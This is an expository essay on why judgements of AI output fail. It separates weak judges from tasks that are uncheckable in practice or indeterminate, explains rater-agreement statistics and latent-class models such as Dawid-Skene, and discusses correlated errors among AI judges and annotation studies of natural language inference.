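# Weak judges or unverifiable tasks: why evaluations of AI output fail

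## Two reasons an evaluation fails

Developers evaluate a model's answers, programs or documents to compare models, to decide whether one is fit for release, and to reward high-scoring outputs during training so that the model produces more like them. A machine can mark arithmetic or a short program, but a person or another AI model has to read a medical summary or a plan for an experiment and form an opinion. Such opinions often conflict or turn out to be wrong. This can happen because the judge lacks skill, time or information, or because the task offers nothing to check the output against. These two problems need different remedies, but they often look the same in the data.

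Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a language model to write research plans and asked 25 machine-learning experts whether the training had helped. For each of 100 research goals, three experts on the topic compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model, with 45 minutes allotted for each comparison. The experts favoured the trained model in 70% of comparisons. But all three agreed on only 33 of the goals, 31 times for the trained model and twice for the original. If they had chosen at random, all three would have agreed on about 25. On the other 67 goals, at least one expert disagreed or perhaps scored the two plans equally.

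Perhaps one plan in each pair was better, but 45 minutes was too short for the experts to find the flaw in the other. It is just as possible that in many pairs neither plan was better overall. The experts usually thought the trained model's plans were sounder and more attentive to the stated requirements, but less feasible and less clear to carry out. An expert who values rigour will then choose one plan and an expert who values simplicity will choose the other, and neither is wrong. Goel and colleagues lean towards this second explanation when they call single comparisons "quite subjective", though their scores fit both. Carrying out both plans in each pair would show which gives better results, but they consider that too slow and expensive.

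### Three cases

A *judge* is a person or AI model that assesses an output. A judge whose labels go into a dataset is usually called a *rater*. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, fixed independently of the judge under test. A *gold label* is the single answer that a dataset records as correct. Gold labels are usually an earlier judge's verdicts, so treating them as the ground truth, as people often do, is risky. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, gives an example in which raters mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. One claim is "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression", and its gold label is "false". A rater who answers "unverifiable" because they don't know which study the claim means is marked wrong, even though the framework presents the claim as having more than one justifiable reading.

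Automatic checks can be faulty too. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out at the command line. The score was 0% on 125 of the tasks because no agent had honestly passed them. After closer review, only 78 of these remained candidates for being truly difficult. Reasons for excluding the others included a broken reference solution or answer check, an environment the agent could not reach, and too little evidence either way.

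The two faults divide into three cases, because a task can be unverifiable in two ways.

A *weak judge* errs where an available judge with more skill, time or information would be right. For example, a homeowner checking newly wired sockets may miss reversed wires that an electrician with a tester would find in a minute. Experts can be weak judges too. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of fact-checking in long AI-written research reports, recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge and hid claims with known answers among those they checked, to find out how often such experts err under a heavy load.

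A question is *uncheckable in practice* when it has a correct answer but no available judge can establish it without spending too much time or money. For example, a 25-kilo sack of rice holds an exact number of grains, but counting them would take a shopkeeper too long to be worthwhile.

A question is *indeterminate* when more than one answer is acceptable, or none is correct. If six people with different palates argue about whether a soup needs more salt, a better taster can't settle the argument, because there is no further fact to discover. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI agents, gives "make this game more fun" as a similar example in software and recommends that benchmarks reject such tasks.

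People use the phrase *unverifiable task* both for tasks whose items mostly can't be checked in practice and for tasks whose items are mostly indeterminate, which obscures the difference between them.

A judge can still be wrong on an indeterminate task, one with no single right answer. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find, mentions the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". Thousands of answers are acceptable, but a judge who rejects Johan Cruyff is wrong. The web-search tasks in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, are similar. A task may ask for three or five items from a longer list of valid ones, and annotators can write criteria and check each response against them. Much therefore depends on whether the judge has to identify a single right answer or only decide whether a given answer is acceptable, which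 is usually possible on these tasks.

Whether a judge is too weak or a task is uncheckable depends on who is judging, with what tools and for how long. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that an answer key makes it trivial to check answers to a maths competition that would otherwise be hard to check. Good test cases do the same for a program that would be tedious to read. Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), has made the same point about the judge. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he told an audience of researchers that supervising an agent smarter than oneself and supervising an agent on hard tasks are in some sense equivalent.

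Time can move a question as well, at a price. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for projects on language models, and each spent about 100 hours on the work. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written the other 24. Reviewers had already scored all of them on paper, and some knew that they were guessing: "This is pretty hard to predict", wrote one. On paper the AI's ideas averaged 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, against 4.8 for the human ones. Once reviewers had experimental results in front of them, the AI's ideas fell to 4.1 and the human ideas stayed at 4.8. (That final gap is within the range of chance for so few projects. The difference between the two drops is not.)

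Whether the first reviewers were weak judges or faced a question that was uncheckable in practice depends on how much an evaluator can spend. For a funder who can pay for 100 hours of work per idea, the question is checkable and the early reviewers lacked information, but for a conference with thousands of submissions it is uncheckable. Both faults probably contributed to the drop in scores. The later reviewers complained about poor results, which nobody could have seen in advance, but also about missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, some of which a careful reader might have spotted in the proposal.

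More skill doesn't help a judge answer an indeterminate question. A judge with a perfect palate, unlimited time and a laboratory could establish how many grams of salt the soup contains, but the six diners would still disagree. Only a different question can be answered, such as whether the soup contains more than eight grams of salt per litre, and the diners weren't arguing about that.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

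Alignment researchers tend to use a different vocabulary that only partly matches these three cases. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. Examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Working out what a research paper implies is an example.

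A fuzzy task, meaning one without firm criteria, can still be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an image contains a bus. Nobody can write down a rule that separates buses from every other pattern of pixels, and there are awkward cases such as toys and burnt-out shells, but almost anyone can look at a photograph and answer correctly at once. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as a fuzzy task on which people can give a model reliable feedback. That is more debatable, because readers may tell good prose from bad and still disagree about which of two good drafts is better.

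They worry more about *hard-to-supervise tasks*, on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. They call a task that is also fuzzy a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". They think that AI safety research is full of such tasks, and that handing it to AI systems could therefore produce convincing but mistaken assurances. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Most physicists believed in it until Michelson and Morley's measurements in 1887, and then Einstein's special relativity in 1905, forced them to give it up.

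The word "systematically" is important in that definition. Adding judges to a panel will cancel out most of their random errors, but if the judges share an error, it will only make the wrong verdict look more certain. A poll of physicists in 1880 would have favoured the aether, and polling twice as many would not have changed the result.

Clear criteria and reliable judges can each occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

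| | People judge the output reliably | People's judgement is systematically flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp task** | The final answer to a competition maths problem, with the answer key at hand | A long written proof with one plausible but false step, read without a proof-checking program |
| **Fuzzy task** | Whether an image contains a bus | What an experiment on today's AI model implies about the safety of a later one |

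The flawed proof belongs in its column even though crisp tasks are supposed to be verifiable, because a clear standard does not guarantee that a given reader can apply it. Bowkis and colleagues themselves list compelling but false proofs among the errors of current models. A program that checks every step would move the proof one column to the left, but no comparable tool exists for the question about the later model.

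The soup has no obvious place in the table. A judgement is flawed only if it falls short of some standard, and where every answer is acceptable, no judgement can. A hard-to-supervise task must therefore have right answers, or at least wrong ones, and it is hard to supervise because the judge is weak or the question cannot be checked in practice. "Fuzzy" is a much looser term. It covers the bus, which anyone can judge; the implications of a paper, which may have a correct reading that few people can see; and the fun of a game, which may have no correct answer. Calling a task fuzzy means that reasonable experts may disagree about it, but does not explain why they do.

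Usage also varies. *benchmarking real work*, a May 2026 post about tests of AI agents on software tasks, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, which would make the bus hardly fuzzy at all. The post does distinguish between tasks that are hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear and tasks where the goal is known but it is hard to check whether it was achieved. These correspond fairly well to indeterminate and uncheckable. Another post, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, objects to dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify, and compares it to splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks which are merely expensive to verify should be a separate class, since AI will probably take them over much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

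### What each fault calls for

A laboratory that blames its judges when the question has no determinate answer will pay for better experts, who will be just as divided. If the judges are in fact weak but the laboratory attributes their disagreement to taste, it will dismiss real errors as opinion and stop looking for them.

Evaluation failures matter most in training. In *training on human feedback*, human judges compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then adjust the first model until its outputs earn high predicted ratings. The method rewards whatever the judges approve of, so it works only as well as their approval matches the quality of the outputs. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expected it to start failing because AI progress raises the difficulty of the tasks that models can attempt, but not of the tasks that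 people can reliably evaluate.

A weak judge needs training, more time or assistance. Bowkis and colleagues mention careful selection and training of judges, screens that direct them to the important decisions in a piece of work, and structured group review. They doubt that this will be enough, because human judgement has limits that training can't remove. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. These methods typically use AI systems to help with the judging, for instance by breaking a question into parts that a person can check, or by debating each other until the dispute comes down to a single point.

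This kind of help assumes that there is a right answer to find. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that a team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 applying scalable oversight to "hard fuzzy tasks" and made little progress. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels do not benefit from reasoning. Another possible explanation is that many of those labels record only one of several acceptable answers, in which case even good help may have little room to raise the score.

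The remedy for an indeterminate question is to word it more clearly or to record the range of acceptable answers. Wording can matter a lot. Goel and colleagues asked their experts how useful each plan would be to an average graduate student, which leaves much room for taste. They also asked which plan would lead to better research outcomes if followed to the word, which is much closer to a prediction that could prove true or false. Where no clearer wording captures what people care about, a dataset can keep all three experts' answers instead of a single winner. *Good Benchmarks* recommends discarding such tasks, which keeps noise out of the scores. But according to *benchmarking real work*, this leaves benchmarks with too few of the fuzzy tasks that make up so much of long software projects, so they may overstate how well AI would do on them.

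When a question can't be checked in practice, evaluators need indirect evidence. The shopkeeper can closely estimate the number of grains in a sack of rice by counting a hundred, weighing them and weighing the sack. This works because rice grains are alike. Safety researchers cannot put an advanced model into a situation where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they test its honesty in milder settings or experiment on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far the results carry over to the dangerous case, which Bowkis and colleagues count among the hardest fuzzy judgements.

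## What agreement between raters can and cannot show

Researchers who lack an answer key usually measure how often their judges agree. This is easy to do by having two people label the same items and counting the matches, but low agreement is harder to explain. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to the standard measures, lists vague instructions, too little training and a subjective task among the possible causes. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low score whether the raters or the task is at fault.

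### Three measures of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters each answer 1,000 yes/no questions and match on 745 of them. Their agreement is 74.5%, but some of those matches are luck. If each rater answered yes to a random half of the questions, they would match on about 500.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

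Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Here κ = (0.745 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.49. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.49 counts as "moderate", though James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

Kappa can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 documents for errors and each passes 95. They both pass the same 92, both fail the same two, and disagree about the other six. They agree on 94%, but two raters who each pass 95% of documents at random would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is therefore only 0.37, which is lower than for the pair above, even though these raters agree far more often.

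*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the 1,000 questions, α = 1 − 0.255 / 0.5, which is again 0.49. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. On a ten-point scale, an analyst can weight each disagreement by its squared difference, so that a 7 against an 8 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 9 counts as 49.

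### Three worlds with the same agreement

Two invented worlds show how little a single agreement figure settles. In both, raters answer yes/no questions and the two answers are equally common.

In World A, every item has a right answer, and each rater independently gets it right 85% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items.

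In World B, raters never make a mistake, but 51% of the items have two acceptable answers, like whether the soup needs more salt, and each rater picks one at random. Raters always agree on the other 49% of items and agree by chance on half of the soup questions, so total agreement is again 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5, or 74.5%. Kappa and alpha are 0.49 in both worlds.

Adding a third rater does not help distinguish the two worlds. At least two of three yes/no answers always match, so an item has three matching pairs if all the raters agree and one if they don't. The pairwise agreement rate therefore determines the share of unanimous items, which is 61.75% in both worlds. Three raters per item is a common design, and Goel and colleagues used it for their research plans.

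Agreement among seven raters does distinguish the two worlds. In World A, the probability that all seven agree on an item is 0.85⁷ + 0.15⁷, or about 32%. In World B, all seven agree on every item in the 49% and, by chance, on a few of the others, for a total of about 50%.

| How seven raters split | World A: right answers, raters 85% accurate | World B: no errors, 51% of items accept both answers |
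|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 32% | 50% |
| 6–1 | 40% | 6% |
| 5–2 | 21% | 17% |
| 4–3 | 7% | 28% |

In World A, many items have one rater who disagrees with the rest, as one would expect from occasional slips. In World B, the raters all agree on a large group of items and split almost evenly on another. A few hundred items would be enough to tell these patterns apart.

That only rules out weak judges whose errors are spread evenly over the items, so it can't reliably separate weak judges from indeterminate questions. World C has another kind of weak judge. Its raters never err on 49% of the items, as in World B, but on the other 51% they have to say whether a sack of rice holds an odd or an even number of grains. Each of these questions has a right answer, but nobody has counted the grains, so every rater guesses.

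The ratings in World C are statistically identical to those in World B. On each contested item, a rater says yes or no with equal probability and independently of the others, so every sequence of seven answers is as likely in one world as in the other. The same holds for 70 raters or 7,000. Yet the raters in World B are always right, while those in World C are wrong on a quarter of all items, so better judges would help only in World C.

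Real people rarely answer at random, and their habits create further patterns in the data. A diner who likes salt will ask for it in soup after soup, so raters with different tastes may form groups. But raters who learned different rules of thumb also form groups, and one of those rules may be wrong.

Analysts can also ask the same rater the same question twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* divides the error in a label into parts due to the item, the rater, and the moment, such as the rater's tiredness. Repeated labels help isolate the part due to the moment. The framework uses a single term for the item, which covers both difficulty and ambiguity. This is reasonable for a statistical model, since the ratings may contain no information that could separate the two, but it means the model cannot distinguish World B from World C.

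More raters are still worth having. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) collected labels from 7 to 15 workers per item on four tasks and found that quality rose and then levelled off as they added workers. They keep the spread of answers because it can reveal an unclear item. In one of their examples, five of ten people describe a sound as "animal", three as "dog barking" and two as "walking". A majority vote would keep only "animal". The spread shows how these ten people heard the clip, but not whether a dog was there, which the person who made the recording might know.

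*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes *ambiguity*, where the instructions do not settle what the label should be, from *impossibility*, where the item lacks the information needed to label it. Clearer instructions can fix ambiguity, but they will not restore the missing half of a cropped photograph. Because both problems may produce the same votes, researchers need to read the instructions and look at the item to tell which one they have.

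### The agreement ceiling

Variation in human labels also limits how high a judge can score against them, and this limit is called the *agreement ceiling*.

A perfect judge gives the right answer wherever there is one and otherwise picks an acceptable answer at random. In World A, it scores 85% against one rater, because the rater is wrong on the other 15% of items. In World B, it scores 74.5%, matching the rater on all the clear items and half of the soup questions. It also scores 74.5% in World C, where it gets every answer right but the rater guesses on half the items.

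A majority vote of seven raters raises the ceiling in World A to almost 99%, because the raters' separate mistakes tend to cancel out. The ceiling stays at 74.5% in the other two worlds, because the majority is still guessing about the rice in one, and diners who disagree with the majority aren't wrong in the other.

Many studies report correlations instead of percentages, and the same limit applies. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for it in 1904:

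observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the labels)

The *reliability* of the labels is the correlation between the labels that two interchangeable raters give the same items. In World A it is 0.49, equal to kappa in this simple case. A judge whose scores correlate perfectly with the truth will therefore show a correlation of √0.49 = 0.70 with a single rater. Statisticians call this loss *attenuation*. If a study reports a correlation of 0.56 between a judge and such labels, the underlying correlation could be as high as 0.80. Averaging seven raters per item raises the reliability to 0.87 and the perfect judge's correlation with the labels to 0.93.

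Researchers sometimes divide an observed correlation by the ceiling to undo the attenuation. This works in World A, but the "true" score in Spearman's formula is the average rating that infinitely many similar raters would give, which need not be the right answer. On the rice questions in World C, that average is halfway between yes and no. A judge who has counted the grains correlates at only 0.49 with a single rater. Dividing by 0.70 raises this to 0.70, still far below the judge's correlation of 1.0 with the right answers.

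Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the ratings they have. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared AI and human judgements on 20 language tasks. It estimated the ceiling by drawing one person's answers at random, comparing them with the group's combined answers, and averaging the result over 1,000 draws. The paper warns that a model may exceed this estimate. This is to be expected, because the estimate measures how well a typical person matches the group, and a judge who is more consistent than a typical person can match it better.

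A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. In World A, two raters agree on 74.5% of items, while a perfect judge agrees with either of them on 85%. This refutes the cruder claim that agreement between two humans is the ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found that claim in journal articles, university lectures and textbook authors' slides. An earlier review had collected 20 systems that beat human agreement.

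Richie and colleagues simulated the simplest form of this situation. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, with a probability of "yes" that depended on a single measured feature. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of these labels and tested it on 100 new items. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, which the annotators sometimes failed to do.

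When the annotators were then given different thresholds for saying yes, the model's lead grew, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The model came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings tested. In the other eight, it lacked a piece of information that the annotators were using.

### Why beating the humans proves little

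An AI judge may match people better than they match one another because the people are weak judges, as in World A, but this can also happen when no one has made a mistake. Suppose that each item is a matter of taste, such as which of two good drafts reads better, and that 70% of people prefer one draft and 30% the other. Two randomly chosen people agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items. A judge that always picks the more popular draft matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, which is 12 points higher.

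The same figures would appear if every item had a right answer and each rater independently chose it 70% of the time. In that case, the humans would be weak raters and the judge would be right every time. So a score above human agreement shows that the judge can predict which answer is more common, but it doesn't show whether that answer is better.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports similar numbers for four people and an AI judge who scored 168 images. The people gave identical scores in 57.6% of pairwise comparisons, while the judge matched their majority 67.9% of the time. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. This is a sensible use of the comparison because it concerns only how well the judge can stand in for the raters. The four people differed widely in strictness. Some of them may have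 rated badly, or they may have reasonably disagreed about what a given score should mean.

The gap can also come from comparing agreement with a person to agreement with an average. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rate scientific figures, two human raters were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while an AI agent was within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time. An average is easier to match than one person's score. If two raters give a figure scores of 3 and 5, they differ by two points, but a judge that gives it a 4 is within one point of both. The paper warns against reading such scores on caption checking as superhuman.

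*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses the agreement between raters to set an upper limit on their accuracy. If each item has only one right answer, two raters who are both right must agree. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed roughly the square root of their agreement rate, provided that one rater's being right does not make the other less likely to be right. In World A that limit is √0.745, or 86%, close to the true 85%.

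They also need a lower limit on the AI model's accuracy. They show that this accuracy is at least as high as the model's agreement with the combined human labels, provided that on items where those labels are wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If the model's lower limit is above the humans' upper limit, they certify the model as better than the average rater. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they put the average human's accuracy at no more than about 88% to 90%, and one model reached 92%.

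The test gives the wrong result for the drafts. Agreement of 58% caps the average human's accuracy at 76%, and with a large panel the judge matches the majority preference on nearly every item. The judge would therefore pass as superhuman at a task on which every human was already right. Xu and colleagues assume one true label per item, which the drafts lack. Their condition on the model can also fail, because a model trained on human labels may learn to repeat human mistakes. They recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of known answers, which have to come from a source other than the ratings.

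### Estimating skill without an answer key

Real raters differ in reliability, unlike the interchangeable raters assumed so far. Many statistical models estimate both how reliable each rater is and which answers are right, using the ratings alone. The method dates back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which addressed how to estimate errors in patients' records when the true facts were unavailable.

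In a simple case, the accuracy of three raters can be worked out from how often they agree, without knowing the correct answers. Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of yes/no items and with Cara on 58%, while Ben and Cara agree on 52%. If their errors are independent, and each rater is as likely to be wrong when the correct answer is yes as when it is no, the only accuracies better than chance that fit these figures are 90% for Ana and 60% each for Ben and Cara. Ana agrees with the others more than they agree with each other because she is right more often.

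The Dawid–Skene model extends this idea to any number of raters and categories. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out its parts. Each item has one true category, which nobody observes. Each rater has an *error matrix*, a table of how likely that rater is to give each label when the true category is yes, when it is no, and so on. To fit the model, a computer alternates between two calculations:

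1. It starts with provisional answers, for example the majority vote on each item.
2. It treats these answers as correct and counts how often each rater gives each label in each true category. This produces the error matrices and the overall frequency of each category.
3. It uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

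Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cara are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Ana says yes to an item, and Ben and Cara say no. If the correct answer is yes, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the correct answer is yes is now 80%, even though most of the raters said no.

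The calculation depends on two assumptions, the first of which is that a true category exists. Pullin and colleagues say the goal is to estimate that category "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". When it is not well defined, the calculation still produces an answer. With three raters per item, the ratings in Worlds A and B are identical, so Dawid–Skene gives the faultless raters of World B an accuracy of 85%. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found the same problem in real ratings of whether conversations were safe. The model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and put most of the probability on "unsafe".

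Seven raters would expose the misfit in World B, since Dawid–Skene cannot easily account for so many unanimous items alongside so many close votes. An analyst might then turn to a model in which items differ in difficulty. One is GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the chance that a rater labels an item correctly:

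P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability and β is the easiness of the item. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when the item's easiness is 2, and 73% of the time when it is 0.5. When the easiness is 0, even the most able rater has only a 50% chance of being right.

GLAD would fit the ratings of World B very well. It would give the clear items a high easiness and the soup questions an easiness of 0, which means that they have a right answer but everyone is guessing. That is true of World C, not World B. GLAD can't represent an item for which both answers are acceptable, so it treats such an item as extremely hard. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the item has a single right answer.

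*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, relates ability and difficulty differently. In a basic version, the chance of success depends on the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty, and a further term can allow for lucky guesses. Examiners look for questions that able candidates get right more often than weak ones. Similarly, if able raters converge on an answer while the others scatter, the question probably has a right answer. But examiners have an answer key. Without one, the model has to estimate ability from agreement, so the "able" raters may only be those who share the dominant taste. In World C this pattern never appears, because no rater is able to answer the rice questions.

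### When raters share their errors

The other assumption behind Dawid–Skene is that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, derives the model's likelihood from this assumption. Under it, any agreement beyond chance counts as a sign of accuracy. The assumption fails when raters learned from the same teacher, follow the same rule of thumb or fall for the same trick.

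Suppose that Ben and Cara took the same course and now always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Ana works independently and is right 90% of the time. She agrees with each of them on 66% of items. The arithmetic that correctly picked out Ana before now gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for Ben and Cara and 66% for Ana. Anyone relying on these estimates would rank the best judge last and accept Ben and Cara's answer whenever Ana disagrees.

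AI judges are especially likely to make the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar data by similar methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 items from each of three language datasets. Each item had been labeled by 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A panel of k judges with correlated errors provides as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) independent judges, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones.

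Nine independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72%, hardly better than its best member. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli also tried Dawid–Skene and weighted voting, which closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels.

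Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable. Kohli's datasets include many items on which people are divided, and if 55 people choose one label and 45 another, nine models that all choose the second may share a reasonable reading. Kohli adjusted for judges' tendency to depart from the majority more often on divided items, which explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. But that adjustment would not remove a shared preference for one of two acceptable readings. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models make similar judgments, but weaker evidence that those judgments are wrong.

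*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* shows how easily such a consensus could be mistaken for knowledge. In this 2026 pilot study on research questions in astronomy, two human readers agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17. Two advanced models from different companies agreed at 0.60 and gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, but they agreed only weakly with either reader. The models may have detected something that the readers missed, or they may have picked up the same habits in training. The paper says that the low human figure "caps everything". This is too strong as a claim about scores, because a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other. But the paper is right that these two readers' labels can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

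Checking how well the model fits may not reveal shared errors. Medical statisticians have studied this problem because they use the same models to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated about half a million data sets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The standard model usually overestimated how many sick patients those two tests would catch. A common check, which plots the correlations that the model leaves unexplained, identified the pair with shared errors in only 12% of data sets. In 65% it wrongly identified the other two tests. The model had probably shifted its estimate of who was sick towards the pair that agreed, as it did with Ben and Cara, so the independent tests appeared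 to fit poorly.

Analysts do better when they know in advance which tests are likely to fail together. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, considered five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Four look for signs of infection in the blood serum, so a patient who gets a wrong result on one may get a wrong result on the others. The fifth, a laboratory culture of the bacterium, is valuable because it fails for different reasons. Researchers know this from how the tests work, before they see any results. Keddie and colleagues recommend a model that allows for shared errors even where researchers only suspect them, because doing so loses little precision. They also found that treating the culture as infallible biased the estimates in every scenario they simulated.

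Judges of AI output need a similar source of evidence from outside the pool, such as an experiment, a measurement or a stronger judge whose skill someone has tested separately. In World C, one person who counts the rice can show that the question had an answer and that the raters were guessing. No check can show this in World B. If nobody finds a way to check an item, the item may be indeterminate, or nobody may have tried the right check yet.

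## Annotation studies that separate mistakes from acceptable differences

Votes alone can't show whether a contested item has a right answer, so some researchers also ask raters to explain each label, judge it again weeks later, or mark every answer they would accept. Much of this work uses *natural language inference*, a task in which a rater reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A pair of sentences may have more than one acceptable label, even though the task resembles a logic exercise.

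### Fifty raters, then a hundred

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowdworkers rate each of nearly 500 sentence pairs. Disagreement very often persisted as more ratings were added, whereas one answer should have stood out if people had disagreed only because of mistakes. It also persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski varied how much context the raters saw. That makes missing context a less likely explanation, because more context should then have moved the raters towards one answer.

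According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), a mixture of bell curves describes the raters' answers on a continuous scale better than a single curve does. The raters tended to cluster around more than one position instead of scattering around a shared average. A mistaken rule of thumb can also split raters in this way.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item. It includes all the development items from the αNLI dataset, but only those items from the SNLI and MNLI datasets on which just three of the five original raters chose the majority label. The SNLI and MNLI parts therefore show how people divide on contested items, but not how common such items are. Researchers still use ChaosNLI to study ambiguous labels, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026).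 In 2021, Uma and colleagues proposed shared competitions for systems that learn from divided labels of this kind.

A hundred labels are enough to measure precisely how people divide between the options. If 60% of people would choose "neutral", a sample of 100 will usually land within ten percentage points of that figure, whereas a sample of five can miss by 40. But knowing how people divide doesn't establish which label, if any, is right.

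*SHALA-LLM* describes how each SNLI writer saw a caption for a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The writer therefore intended a particular label for each sentence, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because raters have to judge what the sentence says, and a writer can fail to say what they meant.

### Asking raters to defend their labels

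Annotators' reasons provide information that their labels alone do not. An annotator who is guessing has no reason to write down, while one who has a real preference can explain it and will probably still hold it a month later.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *VariErr NLI* to separate errors from what they call human label variation, meaning different labels that people give for valid reasons. Four annotators (the first author and Master's students in computational linguistics) each labelled the same 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could choose several labels or answer "I don't know", an answer they gave 331 times. A month or more later, each annotator read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

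In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave all three labels:

- One chose entailment and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". In the second round all four annotators rejected this reason, including the one who had written it.
- Two chose neutral because the text gives a lowest price but no highest price. All four accepted both reasons.
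- One chose contradiction because the text mentions cents and not $5. This annotator later rejected the reason, although two of the others accepted it.

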